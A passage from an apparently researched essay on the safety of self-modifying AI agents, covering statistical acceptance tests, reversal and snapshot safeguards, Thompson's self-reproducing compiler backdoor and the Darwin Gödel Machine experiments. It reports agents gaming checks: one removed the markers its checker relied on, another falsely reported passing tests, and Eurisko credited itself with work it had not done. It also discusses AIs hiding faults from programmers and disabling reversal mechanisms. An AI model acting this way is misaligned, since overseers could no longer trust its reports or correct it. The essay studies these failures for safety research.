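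The researcher then imagined a simulation of the student's brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of small changes. If it relied on careful human reasoning, it would either eventually go wrong or become so cautious that it made far fewer changes. The student found the case for studying Löb's theorem too abstract, and thought that experience with real programs was evidence against it. They disagreed mainly about whether anything short of formal proof can give enough confidence over a very long series of changes. The student's position is stronger for a short series, because the risk of error accumulates less.

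Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives some support to each of them. Lu considers a program that learns a yes-or-no rule from a teacher and must determine when it can safely do without the teacher. In one example, each possible rule adds some of the last three binary digits of a number and answers yes if the total is odd. One rule uses the last two digits, and another uses only the third from the end. The two rules give the same answers for 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) but different answers for 1 (001), so a learner could pass three tests with the wrong rule. If it tests 1, 2 and 4 instead, the answers determine the rule for every number.

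Three well-chosen tests can therefore be as conclusive as a proof if the learner knows enough about the possible rules, much as the student argued. But Lu also proves that no program can produce a sufficient list of tests for every set of rules, even when each set has only two. If two programs agree on every input, a search for a difference between them never ends. So an agent that does not understand its own edits may be unable to tell when it has tested enough. In Lu's experiments, some learners stopped using the teacher once a statistical test indicated an error rate of at most 2%. When some kinds of input were rare, about 91% of these learners passed the test, and their average error was about 0.3%. A learner could pass and still be wrong about some of the rare inputs.

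In a later online discussion, an AI researcher made a more practical case for trying changes out first. An agent could copy itself, apply the change to the copy and see how the copy does on a set of problems the change should affect. The researcher expected most errors to make the agent somewhat worse at its tasks but not dangerous, leaving it competent enough to notice the errors and undo the change. For instance, when OpenAI trained a program to play a video game, a bug penalised it for reaching level 25, but it still played well.

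Other participants asked whether this would work for a change to the way the agent evaluates changes. One imagined an agent considering a change that affects its future actions. The agent expects that if the actions turn out badly, it will be disappointed and correct them, but it fails to foresee that the change will also remove the disappointment. The researcher replied that a capable agent would recognise the danger and take great care, as a sensible person would if handed the controls to their own brain. The critics thought that an agent might need a complicated theory to reason correctly about self-modification, and that it could gain the ability to change itself before it had one.

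An agent can try a change on a copy of itself and judge the results before adopting it. This works well for catching harms that occur often. It works much less well for rare harms, which would take an impractical number of trials to detect, and for harms that appear only in conditions unlike the tests. A copy with altered goals might also behave well during the trial to win the original's approval.

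### A fixed budget of error

An agent can also use statistical tests with a known chance of error, but the more tests it runs, the more likely it is to make at least one error. Suppose it accepts any change that passes a test at the usual 5% level, so that a useless change passes one time in twenty. If it tests 100 useless changes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or more than 99%.

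Wu and colleagues deal with this by making each test stricter than the one before. Their Statistical Gödel Machine starts with a total budget of error, δ, and allows the *k*-th test an error rate of at most

δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)].

With a budget of 5%, this is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, 0.045% for the tenth and 0.0005% for the hundredth. Since 1/[*k*(*k* + 1)] equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the sum over all tests is δ times

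(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + …

Everything after the first 1 cancels, so the total never exceeds δ. The agent therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement, no matter how many changes it tests. The tests do not have to be independent, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Tests that end in rejection also count toward this total.

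The researchers demonstrated the method on a neural network that sorts pictures into 100 categories. They trained three copies of the network further, each with a different setting for how fast it learns, and proposed the most accurate copy as a replacement. To test it, they drew 25,000 pictures at random from a reserved set and counted those that only one of the two networks sorted correctly. The new network alone was right 3,941 times and the old one alone 954 times. If the new network were no better, it should have been right in at most about half of these cases, so luck was not a plausible explanation and the system adopted it. On other pictures not used in the decision, the new network was 77.4% accurate and the old one 65.4%. The next proposal had seemed 0.4 percentage points better during development, but in the test it alone was right 401 times and the network it would have replaced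 405 times, so the system rejected it.

This strictness causes the system to miss improvements. Wu and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the true effect of every change, and compared the shrinking budget with a plain 5% test. In one setting with mostly small improvements, nearly 18 improvements were available per run on average, of which the plain test accepted 1.3 and the budgeted test 0.3. The budget also reduced the share of runs in which the agent accepted a change that was not an improvement, from about 4% to 0.15%. But nearly all the errors it avoided were changes with no effect, and even with the plain test, the agent accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. In this setting, then, using the budget meant losing most of the progress for very little extra safety. The loss was much smaller in another setting, where the largest improvements were two and a half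 times as big. There, the plain test accepted about 5.4 improvements per run and the budgeted test about 5.0.

The researchers also simulated a program that adjusts its method for calculating areas under curves. When the program accepted changes after trying them on only eight problems, it adopted a harmful change in 76.5% of runs. It never did so with either the plain test or the budgeted one, though the budgeted test used about nine times as many trials as the eight-problem check. Most of the benefit came from using either test instead of the eight-problem check.

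How much progress the budget costs depends on how much evidence the agent can collect. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number of observations that is enough for one version of their test:

*n* > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the size of the improvement, α is the error rate that the test allows and β is the chance of missing the improvement. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the improvement is 0.1 and the agent accepts a 10% chance of missing it. With a total budget of 5%, it needs about 2,400 observations for its first test, 5,000 for its hundredth and 6,300 for its thousandth. The growing strictness is thus affordable if more data are available. Small improvements are the larger expense, because halving μ quadruples the number. In the simulations each test could use at most 512 observations, and the chance of accepting an improvement of 0.1 fell from about 29% at the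 5% level to under 5% by the tenth test. Under a permanent limit like this one, the agent will almost surely stop accepting changes at some point, though the proof gives no useful estimate of when.

Wu and colleagues credit Jean Feng and two co-authors, who studied a related problem in medicine in 2021, when they examined how regulators could approve updates to software that makes predictions about patients. If a regulator accepts every update that is not much worse than the last version, many small declines can add up to a large one, which Feng's team called bio-creep. Gandhi's values declined in the same way, one pill at a time. A Statistical Gödel Machine avoids this by requiring each new version to be better than the one in use, and by using the same measure of "better" throughout.

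### When a higher score makes learning harder

The budgeted test uses freshly drawn data for every proposal. Agents often have to reuse a limited dataset, and they may also change how they learn from it. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) found that such an agent can repeatedly raise its score while losing any guarantee that it is still learning.

In their main example, an agent learns to label the numbers between −1 and 1 as yes or no. It fits a polynomial, a curve built from powers of *x*, and answers yes where the curve is above zero. A straight line crosses zero at most once, so its answers can switch between yes and no at most once. A polynomial of degree *d*, whose highest power is *x*^*d*, can switch up to *d* times, which is enough to fit any labels on *d* + 1 different numbers. A learner's VC dimension, a measure of its capacity, is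 the largest number of examples it can fit whatever their labels.

Suppose the agent has 20 examples and raises the degree of its polynomial by one whenever this improves its score. By degree 19 it can fit all 20 perfectly, even if the labels are random, so a perfect score is no evidence that it will label the next number correctly. Extra capacity can also make corrections less effective. If a teacher corrects 50 examples of a mistake, an agent with enough capacity can treat them as 50 exceptions and keep making the mistake everywhere else.

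Wang and colleagues prove when an agent that can change itself keeps the guarantee that enough data will bring it close to the best predictor available to it, however the data are distributed. It keeps this guarantee if and only if everything it could turn itself into, taken as a single set, has finite capacity. Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough, because an agent that can switch to any predictor can fit anything, even if each version is restricted to one fixed predictor and so has no capacity of its own.

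To stay within the limit, they propose a two-gate rule. The agent chooses a cap *K* on capacity before it looks at its validation data, which are examples it keeps apart from those it trains on. It then accepts a change only if both of these hold:

- the error on the validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ;
- the changed agent stays within a fixed family of predictors whose total capacity is at most *K*.

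Here ε is the most by which a measured error is likely to differ from the true one, and τ is the smallest improvement the agent will accept. The agent doubles ε because the old version may have looked worse than it was and the new one better than it is. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least τ. This also limits the number of changes. If the true error starts at 30%, the best possible is 10% and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20.

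The size of ε is roughly √((*K* + ln(1/δ))/*n*), where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If the constant in front is 1, *n* is 10,000 and δ is 5%, a change must cut the measured error by τ plus about 7 percentage points when *K* is 10, and by τ plus about 63 points when *K* is 1,000. Hardly any change could achieve the second. A high cap therefore makes improvements very hard to confirm, while a low one may exclude the best predictors. However, the agent can use the same validation data for any number of changes, because ε covers every predictor in the family at once.

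Modern neural networks have enormous capacity and still learn well, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Their theorem concerns the worst case, so an agent that exceeds the cap loses a guarantee but may still learn. They also show that an agent can increase its own capacity without limit, but they assume that its utility function directly rewards capacity. They further assume that the data come from a fixed source, which is often untrue when an agent's actions affect what it sees next. The result is best read as a warning that a rising score on limited data can be misleading. This problem becomes more serious the more freely an agent can extend what it can learn.

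### Who guards the test

A two-gate rule is useless if the agent can edit the gates. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may have a reason to do so, since the cap will sometimes prevent it from getting a higher score. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, having someone else enforce it, or requiring any new rule to preserve the same cap. They do not claim to have solved the regress that follows, in which each safeguard needs another to protect it. Wu and colleagues keep the test, its data and the record of the error budget out of the agent's reach. These methods can make changes to an agent's abilities testable, but only by forbidding the agent to change part of how it judges changes. One participant in a discussion of tiling agents favoured accepting such a fixed part, because it might allow useful guarantees without first overcoming the Löbian obstacle.

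In a follow-up, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that a self-modifying agent should also remain teachable, meaning that it can still learn from corrections after any series of changes its rules allow. An agent could behave well in every test and yet have changed so that later feedback hardly affects it. They therefore propose extending the two-gate rule to reject any change that makes the agent too hard to correct. A tester could measure teachability by giving the agent a fixed batch of corrections and checking how much its behaviour changes on related problems outside the batch.

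Their experiment gives only weak support for this. They trained one simple classifier up to a set limit and another well past it, then gave both the same corrections. Before the corrections, their accuracy was nearly identical, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The corrections raised accuracy on held-out problems of the kind they covered by 0.50 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.44 for the second. The gains varied between runs by several times the difference between the two classifiers. The second classifier had also only been trained for longer and had not chosen any change to itself. The proposed test still seems sensible, because it checks for a harm that an ordinary performance test would miss.

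### Harms outside the objective

All these methods require someone to state in advance what counts as better. Suppose an assistant program is judged by the share of questions it answers correctly, and a change makes it more accurate but also more likely to flatter its users. A test with 25,000 questions could confirm the gain in accuracy almost beyond doubt, but another million questions would not reveal the flattery, because the test doesn't score it. Wu and colleagues say that careful control of error cannot make up for a badly chosen objective.

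An average can also hide a rare but disastrous error. If the change makes the assistant give lethal medical advice once in 100,000 questions, a test of 25,000 questions has about a 22% chance of including at least one such answer, which would count as just one wrong answer among thousands. A designer who foresees the danger can penalize such answers very heavily or test for them separately, although each separate test uses part of the error budget.

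A proof has the same problem. If a Gödel machine's utility function leaves out kindness, and being kind takes time, the machine may be able to prove that it should delete whatever makes it kind. The proof would be correct, and people would discover the harm only after the machine had changed.

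## What it takes to undo a change

If a harmful change gets past every test, the agent may still recover by undoing it. For that to happen, three things must be true:

- somebody notices the harm;
- the changed agent, or someone with power over it, wants the change undone;
- the means of undoing it still work.

A change can remove the ability to detect a problem, the motive to fix it, or the means to undo it. Imagine a program that logs its mistakes and loads an earlier version of itself if the log gets too long. If an edit stops it logging certain mistakes, it won't detect that it is making more of them. If an edit changes its aims so that mistakes no longer matter to it, the log will fill up and the program will do nothing. If an edit breaks the routine that loads earlier versions, the program may detect the problem but will be unable to go back.

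An agent may also want a repair and never make it. Suber lists the ability to set priorities and the willingness to defer gratification among the things a machine could lose by editing itself. A machine without that willingness might agree that it needs repair and still put it off, because the work is tedious now and the benefit comes only later.

Other people can sometimes notice or reverse a change when the changed agent would not. A friend may notice that someone has become reckless, and a doctor can switch off a brain stimulator even if the patient is delighted with it.

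### How reliable reversal has to be

Trying a change and undoing it if it fails can sound almost free. A simple calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much depends on the undoing. Suppose a change helps with probability *p*, bringing a gain *g*, and otherwise does harm *h*. If someone undoes the harm with probability *u*, the average value of a trial is

*pg* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *u*)*h*.

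Let *p* be 0.1, and let *g* and *h* both be 1. If reversal is certain, a trial is worth +0.1, so the agent gains on average by trying changes even though nine in ten fail. If each of the three conditions instead holds with probability 0.9, given that the ones before it hold, then *u* is 0.9³, or 0.729, and a trial is worth about −0.14. The agent breaks even when *u* is about 0.89, which requires each condition to hold about 96% of the time. If the harm is ten times as large as the gain, each must hold about 99.6% of the time.

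The break-even point depends on how the helpful changes compare with the harmful ones, so changes with no effect don't alter it. Of the random edits that Ling and colleagues made to a small language model, 24 seemed to help and 78 did harm. If all the gains were real and the same size as the harms, an agent facing those odds would break even with *u* at about 0.69. With the odds that Dolan and colleagues measured for mutations in the dengue virus, *u* would have to be between about 0.95 and 0.99.

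The formula leaves out harm done before the reversal. In the example where reversal is certain, the expected gain falls to zero if failed changes do, on average, a ninth of their full harm before anyone undoes them. The formula also assumes that nobody undoes a good change by mistake.

### Changes that expire unless someone keeps them

When a user changed the screen resolution, Windows XP switched to the new setting and asked whether to keep it. If the user didn't confirm within a few seconds, Windows restored the old setting. A bad setting might leave the screen unreadable, and a user who can't read the screen probably won't find the right button.

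In an online discussion of self-modification, someone proposed the same arrangement for changes to minds. It would work well for an edit that left an agent unconscious or badly confused. The agent would fail to confirm the change, and the old version would return without anyone having to notice the harm or decide to act. But an agent whose values have changed can still confirm the change and may be eager to do so, as Gandhi would be after taking the murder pill.

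A reader of Suber's essay proposed a stricter arrangement without the button. Someone else reverses every change after a short, fixed time, whatever the changed agent wants. The restored agent then reviews its memories and any recordings of the trial, and uses its old judgement to decide whether to try the change for longer.

One way to undo a change is to restore the agent from a snapshot after a trial period. A short trial misses slow harms, but a long one gives the changed agent more time to disable whatever will reverse the change. The restored agent has no memory of the trial, so it must judge the change from recordings, which the changed agent may have edited or staged. If the agent keeps its memories of the trial, the restoration is incomplete, and those memories might carry over some of the new values.

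A person could instead appoint a guardian. In John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, people can sign a contract that lets someone else use force to stop them from making harmful changes to their own minds. A guardian can respond to circumstances that nobody could have listed in advance. But if the person can cancel the contract at any time, they can cancel it just before doing what it was meant to prevent. If they can't cancel it, they depend on the guardian's judgement and honesty.

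Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ethical Injunctions* considers a reversal rule inside the agent itself. He imagined an AI whose programmers are still shaping its goals. If they make a serious mistake, the AI will usually not want them to correct it, and a sufficiently capable AI may hide the problem from them. He therefore suggested that the AI shut down if it ever concludes that it should deceive its programmers. The shutdown must be automatic, because an AI that first calculated whether shutting down was worthwhile would use its faulty goals and probably decide against it.

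One objection is that the AI could allow for the possibility of faulty goals and then recalculate. Yudkowsky replied that this reasoning might be corrupted too. He hoped that an AI with sound goals would preserve the rule while rewriting itself, because it would understand that a later decision to deceive probably meant something had gone wrong. But he had not worked out the mathematics, and he thought a makeshift version would fail.

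Even if it worked, the rule would catch only faults that led the AI to choose deception. An AI that had become careless, or that gave its programmers false information it believed to be true, would keep running. A shutdown also wouldn't remove the fault, so the programmers would still have to find it or load an earlier version.

### Old selves with a veto

The reader who proposed enforced reversal also suggested keeping snapshots of oneself from several stages of life and letting them veto new changes. A snapshot still has the old values, so it may object to a change that the current self welcomes. This works only if someone runs the snapshots and tells them the truth about the proposed change, and if the current self cannot erase them.

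The same reader saw that a changed agent with bad aims could get round the safeguard by proposing a long series of harmless changes and storing a new snapshot after each. The new snapshots would share its aims, and with enough of them, it could get approval to erase the old ones. If there were five old snapshots, it would need six new ones to win a simple majority vote. Requiring a two-thirds majority would raise that number only to ten.

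Giving every snapshot an absolute veto prevents this, since no number of new snapshots can outvote an old one. But it can also stop the agent from improving. If each of 20 snapshots has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a good change, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real snapshots of one agent would share many opinions, so their objections would overlap more than independent ones, but each additional veto still makes change harder.

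Old selves can also be poor judges. As an infant, the reader cared mainly about food and comfort, and a snapshot from that time might have vetoed every later interest. The reader also worried that it would be unethical to keep a twentieth-century person running into the distant future as a safeguard, but saw no better protection against drifting into aims that the present self would abhor.

To undo a change that has already happened, the snapshots would need the power to order a restoration, not just to veto new changes. The tools for carrying out the restoration would also have to work.

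### A compiler that reproduces its own alteration

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text programmers write, into an executable, the form a computer runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates. They then use the existing executable to build the next one, so they are changing the same tool they use to make the change.

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how this can make a change persist after every trace of it has gone from the source code. He began with a harmless example. A programmer wants a compiler to recognise a new symbol for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. The existing compiler rejects the symbol, so the programmer writes the number 11 into the source and builds a new executable. That executable contains the number, so the programmer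 can then replace the 11 in the source with the symbol itself. Every later compiler still inherits the number.

An innocent mistake could persist in the same way. If the programmer had typed 12 and then switched to the self-referring definition, the source would look correct, but every compiler built from it would get the character wrong.

Thompson then described how he deliberately changed a compiler so that it inserted a hidden flaw into one other program. He also made the compiler recognise its own source code and put both alterations into any new compiler it built from that source. He could then remove the alterations from the source. Anyone who read the source would find nothing wrong, but rebuilding from it with the altered compiler would produce another altered compiler. He concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from this.

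The clean source code is much like an undamaged snapshot. The compiler's owners may very much want to restore it, but they can only compile it with the altered compiler.

Thompson also tried this in practice. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a software security specialist's website, a bug made Thompson's altered compiler one byte longer at each rebuild. The people using it noticed and experimented with it until they broke the part that reproduced the alteration. Thompson was not sure they ever understood what they had fixed. Without the bug, they would have had no such clue.

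Wheeler also relays the account of a programmer who, after 15 days on a program that kept misbehaving, traced the problem to the compiler. The programmer rebuilt the compiler from source, but the problem remained because a former graduate student had changed the compiler so that it altered any new version of itself that it compiled.

### Checking with an independent compiler

An altered compiler can be rebuilt with itself and produce an identical copy, because it reproduces the alteration along with everything else. Getting an identical copy is therefore useful for showing that the owners have the right source and settings, but it is little evidence that the compiler is sound.

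Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a better test from a short suggestion that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It uses a second compiler that doesn't descend from the suspect one. In the simplest case, where the owners say they built the suspect compiler with an earlier build of the same source, the steps are:

1. Use the independent compiler to build a new compiler from the suspect compiler's source.
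2. Use this new compiler to translate the same source again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect executable, bit by bit.

The compiler from step 1 will usually look different from the suspect one, because two compilers rarely translate a program identically. But it should behave as the source describes, so given the same source, it should produce exactly what an unaltered version of the suspect compiler would. If the suspect executable contains something that isn't in the source, the comparison will show a difference. If an older version with different source built the suspect compiler, step 1 uses the older version's source instead.

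The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Even then, a mismatch can have a harmless cause, such as a date stored in the file, so it needs investigating. Wheeler proved that, under his stated assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to the source. He also tested the method on four compilers. One was a small compiler that already contained a self-reproducing alteration, and the method produced the clean version and revealed the additions. Another was GCC, a large, widely used compiler whose executable matched the result exactly.

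Wheeler points out that replacing the suspect compiler with the independent one only changes which compiler people have to trust completely. If they use the independent compiler to check the suspect one instead, a hidden alteration has to affect both in matching ways to escape notice. The independent compiler may be slow or have faults, and could even contain malicious code, as long as none of this affects the check.

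A match is therefore stronger evidence the more the two compilers differ. Developers of GNU Mes, a compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building other software, rebuilt it on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC and got identical results. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it raised confidence only somewhat, because the systems shared many components. Comparing the judgments of several snapshots of one agent has a similar weakness, because a flaw that predates all of them will not show up as a disagreement.

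A match also shows only that the executable does what its source describes. If the source contains a harmful instruction, both compilers will translate it faithfully, and people still have to find it by reading the code. Wheeler still considers this a large improvement, since programmers can read source code far more easily than executables.

Nobody has a readable description of a human brain that an independent tool could use to rebuild it, so doctors usually have to remove the cause of a change, for example by stopping a drug, and wait to see how much the brain recovers. A program stored as a file is easier to restore, because an ordinary copying tool can put the old file back without running the changed program. This works as long as the changed program could not have altered the copying tool or the saved copy of the old file.

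### Damage outside the agent

Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo what it did in the meantime. If Gandhi took the murder pill for a week and then recovered completely, his victims would still be dead. Suber imagines machines whose experiments on themselves make them hostile to their friends or unable to finish a symphony. Restoring a snapshot could bring back their old temperament and talent, but their friends would remember how the machines had treated them.

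Some of this damage can also reintroduce the original fault. Wheeler warns that an attacker who has long controlled a compiler may have used it to break into many other systems, and may be able to return and alter the repaired compiler. A changed agent could likewise leave instructions for its restored self or persuade people to repeat the change.

An agent can limit such damage by testing the change without access to money, weapons or other people. But the more isolated the test, the less the agent learns about how it would behave with that access.

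## Experiments with programs that rewrite their own code or instructions

Self-modification is easiest to study in programs, because a researcher can copy them and score every version. In most experiments so far, the program has also been unable to change the tests or the stored versions. These conditions make self-modification much easier to test and undo than it would be for a person who changes their own brain, or for a program with no outside help.

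### Rules that edited rules

Douglas Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that looked for new ideas in fields such as number theory, chip design and a war game about spaceships. It followed hundreds of rules of thumb, including one that recommended splitting any task list more than four times the average length. Eurisko stored its rules in the same form as the other concepts it worked on, so a rule for modifying concepts could also modify rules.

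Lenat's earlier program, AM, had invented mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language LISP, and many of the results were useful. Lenat came to think this was because LISP is closely related to mathematics, so a small change to the code usually made a meaningful change to the idea. When he applied the same kinds of change to rules of thumb, the new rules were almost always useless and often harmful. He then designed a language that divided each rule into dozens of labelled parts, such as its conditions and actions. Small changes to these parts usually produced sensible variants.

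The share of changes that do harm therefore depends partly on how a designer writes the system. Suber had the same concern when he warned about precise tools. Lenat could reduce the problem by redesigning his program's language, but nobody can do this for a brain.

Changes to rules were also harder to test than changes to other concepts. Lenat estimated that testing a rule took about ten times as much effort, because the program might have to use the rule to create and test a dozen concepts before it could evaluate the rule.

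The war game gave Eurisko an outside test. Players had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles, and its fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game. Eurisko won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules.

Eurisko rated its concepts from 0 to 1,000. Its rating for energy guns fell from 500 to 100 during the simulations because ships could carry enough armour to be immune to them. From this the program derived the rule that a weapon that cannot hit anything at some range is probably not worth buying in quantity. Lenat thought the rule was good, but lack of range was not the guns' main problem, so a useful change can evidently come from a wrong diagnosis.

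Eurisko also kept a record of which rule had created each concept. At first every entry listed "Lenat", but as the program ran, more and more entries named its rules instead, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*. LessWrong's page on Eurisko describes a rule that inserted its own name as the creator of useful rules it had not discovered, which made the program use it more often. By the usual account, Lenat responded by moving a small part of the program to where the rules could not change it. In another story about Eurisko, the program wrote a rule for deleting all machine-written rules, and that rule deleted itself before it could delete any others.

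Lenat usually repaired Eurisko himself. He ran it overnight and checked it in the morning, sometimes removing errors or unpromising rules and adding new rules. He had also entered 146 concepts by hand to prepare it for the war game. The tournament victories were partly his work, and they don't show how the program would have developed without his intervention.

### Damage to the part that makes the changes

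Lenat originally also let Eurisko edit the procedure it used to choose what to work on and which rules to apply, so that it could improve that procedure. He reported that its changes always introduced bugs, which he attributed to its poor grasp of programming and of how learning works.

In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a program that uses a language model to read and rewrite its own code while running. It is named after the Gödel machine, which relies on proofs, but it relies on test scores instead. The program reads its code, tries it on sample problems, makes changes and repeats. It can also change the routine that decides what to change next.

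The agent started with a standard method, asking the model to reason step by step, which scored 28.0% on a set of mathematics problems in several languages. The best version it produced scored 64.2%. When Yin and colleagues removed the restrictions on what it could use, it reached 90.6%, largely because it had begun asking a more powerful language model for help. This is a sensible way to solve more problems, but it hardly improves the agent's own reasoning.

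To see how reliable the process was, Yin and colleagues ran it 100 times on these problems. In 92 runs the score dropped at some point, but the agent usually recovered by trying something else or returning to an earlier version. In 14 runs it ended with a lower score than it started with. In four runs the agent stopped unexpectedly, typically after it had edited its own improvement module and broken the code it needed to repair the mistake.

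The rate per run was low partly because the runs were short. If each run contained 30 edits, for example, a run of 1,000 edits at the same rate per edit would have a 74% chance of at least one such breakdown.

A safeguard also helped keep the rate low. If an action caused an error, the agent dropped the rest of its planned sequence and carried the error message into its next step. Without this safeguard, it scored 49.4% on the mathematics problems instead of 64.2%.

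### Keeping every version that still works

An agent that edits its only copy risks everything on each edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, avoided this by keeping an archive of past versions. Their agents fix faults in software. Each consists of a language model, which stays the same throughout, and the code around it, which the agent can edit. This code includes the tools for viewing and changing files and the instructions for using them. The process starts with one simple agent and repeats these steps:

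1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent with a higher score or fewer offspring is more likely to be the parent, but every agent has some chance.
2. It usually picks, at random, a task that the parent failed. A language model reads the record of the attempt and proposes a general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent writes the proposed improvement into a copy of its own code. The result is a child.
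4. The system tests the child on ten programming tasks, and on 50 or 60 more if it does well enough.
5. A child that still runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards any other child.

Each run had 80 rounds. A run on SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in Python software, took about two weeks, and the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had made some practical improvements. The original could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but a later version could replace a chosen piece of text. Another change was to attempt a task several times and have a language model pick the best attempt.

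Some of the gain might come from luck or peculiarities of the test, since the system selects whatever scores well. But at least part of it was real, because the best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice the original agent's score, and those tasks played no part in its selection.

Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A rule that accepts only improvements, such as the one in Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine, would have discarded both. Keeping poor versions is safe here because the archive also keeps the good ones, and the agents cannot edit the archive or the procedure for choosing parents.

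### A judge that relied on the agent's own records

Zhang and colleagues also used their system to try to fix a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a made-up tool call and result instead of using the tool. In one case it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever the agent actually used a tool. If the model imitated the log in its own text, it tended to copy the markers too, and a checking function counted the copied markers as invented tool use. An agent could score up to 2 points, and it earned the second only if it invented nothing and used a tool every time it called the language model.

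One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. Despite instructions not to change the markers that the checking function relied on, it had removed the code that wrote them. The model could still report tool use that had not happened, but the function could no longer detect it. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The changes in its lineage included better logging and attempts to delete descriptions of invented tool use.

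The researchers saw less of this gaming when they hid the checking function from the agents, but hiding it was not enough because the function depended on markers that the agent's own code produced. Eurisko's ratings had the same weakness, since they depended on records that its rules could edit. A check on a self-modification is reliable only if the modification cannot alter the check or the evidence it uses. In the agents' case, people could still see what had happened by reading the modified code, which is much harder with a change inside a neural network or a brain.

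### What one edit does on average

A self-modifying system's score could rise from 20% to 50% because most of its edits help, or because it builds mainly on the helpful ones even though edits help and harm about equally often. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine to investigate which explanation is closer to the truth.

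In the main run on SWE-bench, the logs allow a comparison between parent and child for 39 edits that left a working agent. These edits changed the score by an average of +1.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. The standard error of the average is about 1.2 points, so the true average could easily be zero. Out of 58 tasks, a typical edit repaired about seven and broke about six. Some of those differences are noise, because the system scored each agent only once and a language model does not always give the same answer to the same problem.

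The average also leaves out the worst edits, the 51% of attempts in this run that did not produce a working agent. An agent that edited itself directly, with no backup copy, would probably have stopped working within its first few edits.

Selection can turn edits like these into a large gain. From the logs, He estimated that the true effects of working edits had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Suppose the effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and each test adds a random error of 2.3 points. If a system makes ten working copies with different edits and keeps the one with the highest test score, that copy's true score will average about 9 points above its parent's. Three rounds would take an agent from 20% to nearly 50%, using 30 working copies.

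The Darwin Gödel Machine does not select in rounds, but its choice of parents has a similar effect. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

1 / [(1 + e^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × (1 + *c*)],

where *s* is its score as a fraction and *c* is the number of children it already has. With equal numbers of children, an agent that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to be the next parent as one that solves 20%. Each agent's first child then halves its chance, which gives other promising agents a turn.

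Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without an archive, in which each working child replaced its parent. Its best score rose from 20% to only 23.3% in 80 rounds. A simulation of both runs, using edits whose true effect averaged zero, produced a median best score of 51% with the archive and 24% without it, almost exactly matching the real runs.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation's settings came from the same runs that it reproduces. For the run without an archive, the simulation also assumed that edits had no true effect, so the simulated score could rise only through noise. He presents the simulation as a check that selection is enough to explain the results, and does not claim that it rules out other explanations. The flat run does limit how much a typical edit could have helped. If the true effects in that run had a standard deviation of 2 points,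 an average gain of about half a point per edit would probably have taken the best score above 23.3%.

### Does seeing a failure help to fix it?

Even if edits do no good on average, each one might still tend to fix the problem that prompted it. The logs allow a fair test of this, because the system picked the task that prompted each edit at random from those the parent had failed. If the choice of task made no difference to the edit, the child should solve that task about as often as the parent's other failed tasks.

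Across both benchmarks, 145 edits qualified for this test. Children solved the task that prompted the edit 12 times (8.3%), when about 16 would be expected by chance. They solved 11.6% of the parents' other failures, and the difference between the two rates is small enough to be due to chance. The test could have missed a modest benefit, but it had a 96% chance of detecting an advantage of ten percentage points.

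The edits may still have been useful. A better tool for changing files could help equally with every failed task, and the test would then show no special benefit for any of them. The proposals are meant to be general improvements, and the agent that writes the code receives the proposal but not the failure that led to it. Early in the main run, three different failures led to the same proposal, which was to let the agent change a range of lines instead of a whole file.

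Sometimes the system gave an agent a goal the designers had written, such as to stop exceeding its input length limit. Every child with this goal that survived to full testing exceeded the limit less often than its parent. But only 18% of attempts with the goal produced such a child, compared with 40% of other attempts. Counting all attempts, there was only weak evidence that naming the problem helped to solve it.

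### Why editing oneself worked better than a fixed editor

The strongest evidence in favour of self-modification comes from a comparison with a version in which the original agent edited all its descendants and never changed itself. On SWE-bench, 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent did all the editing. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%.

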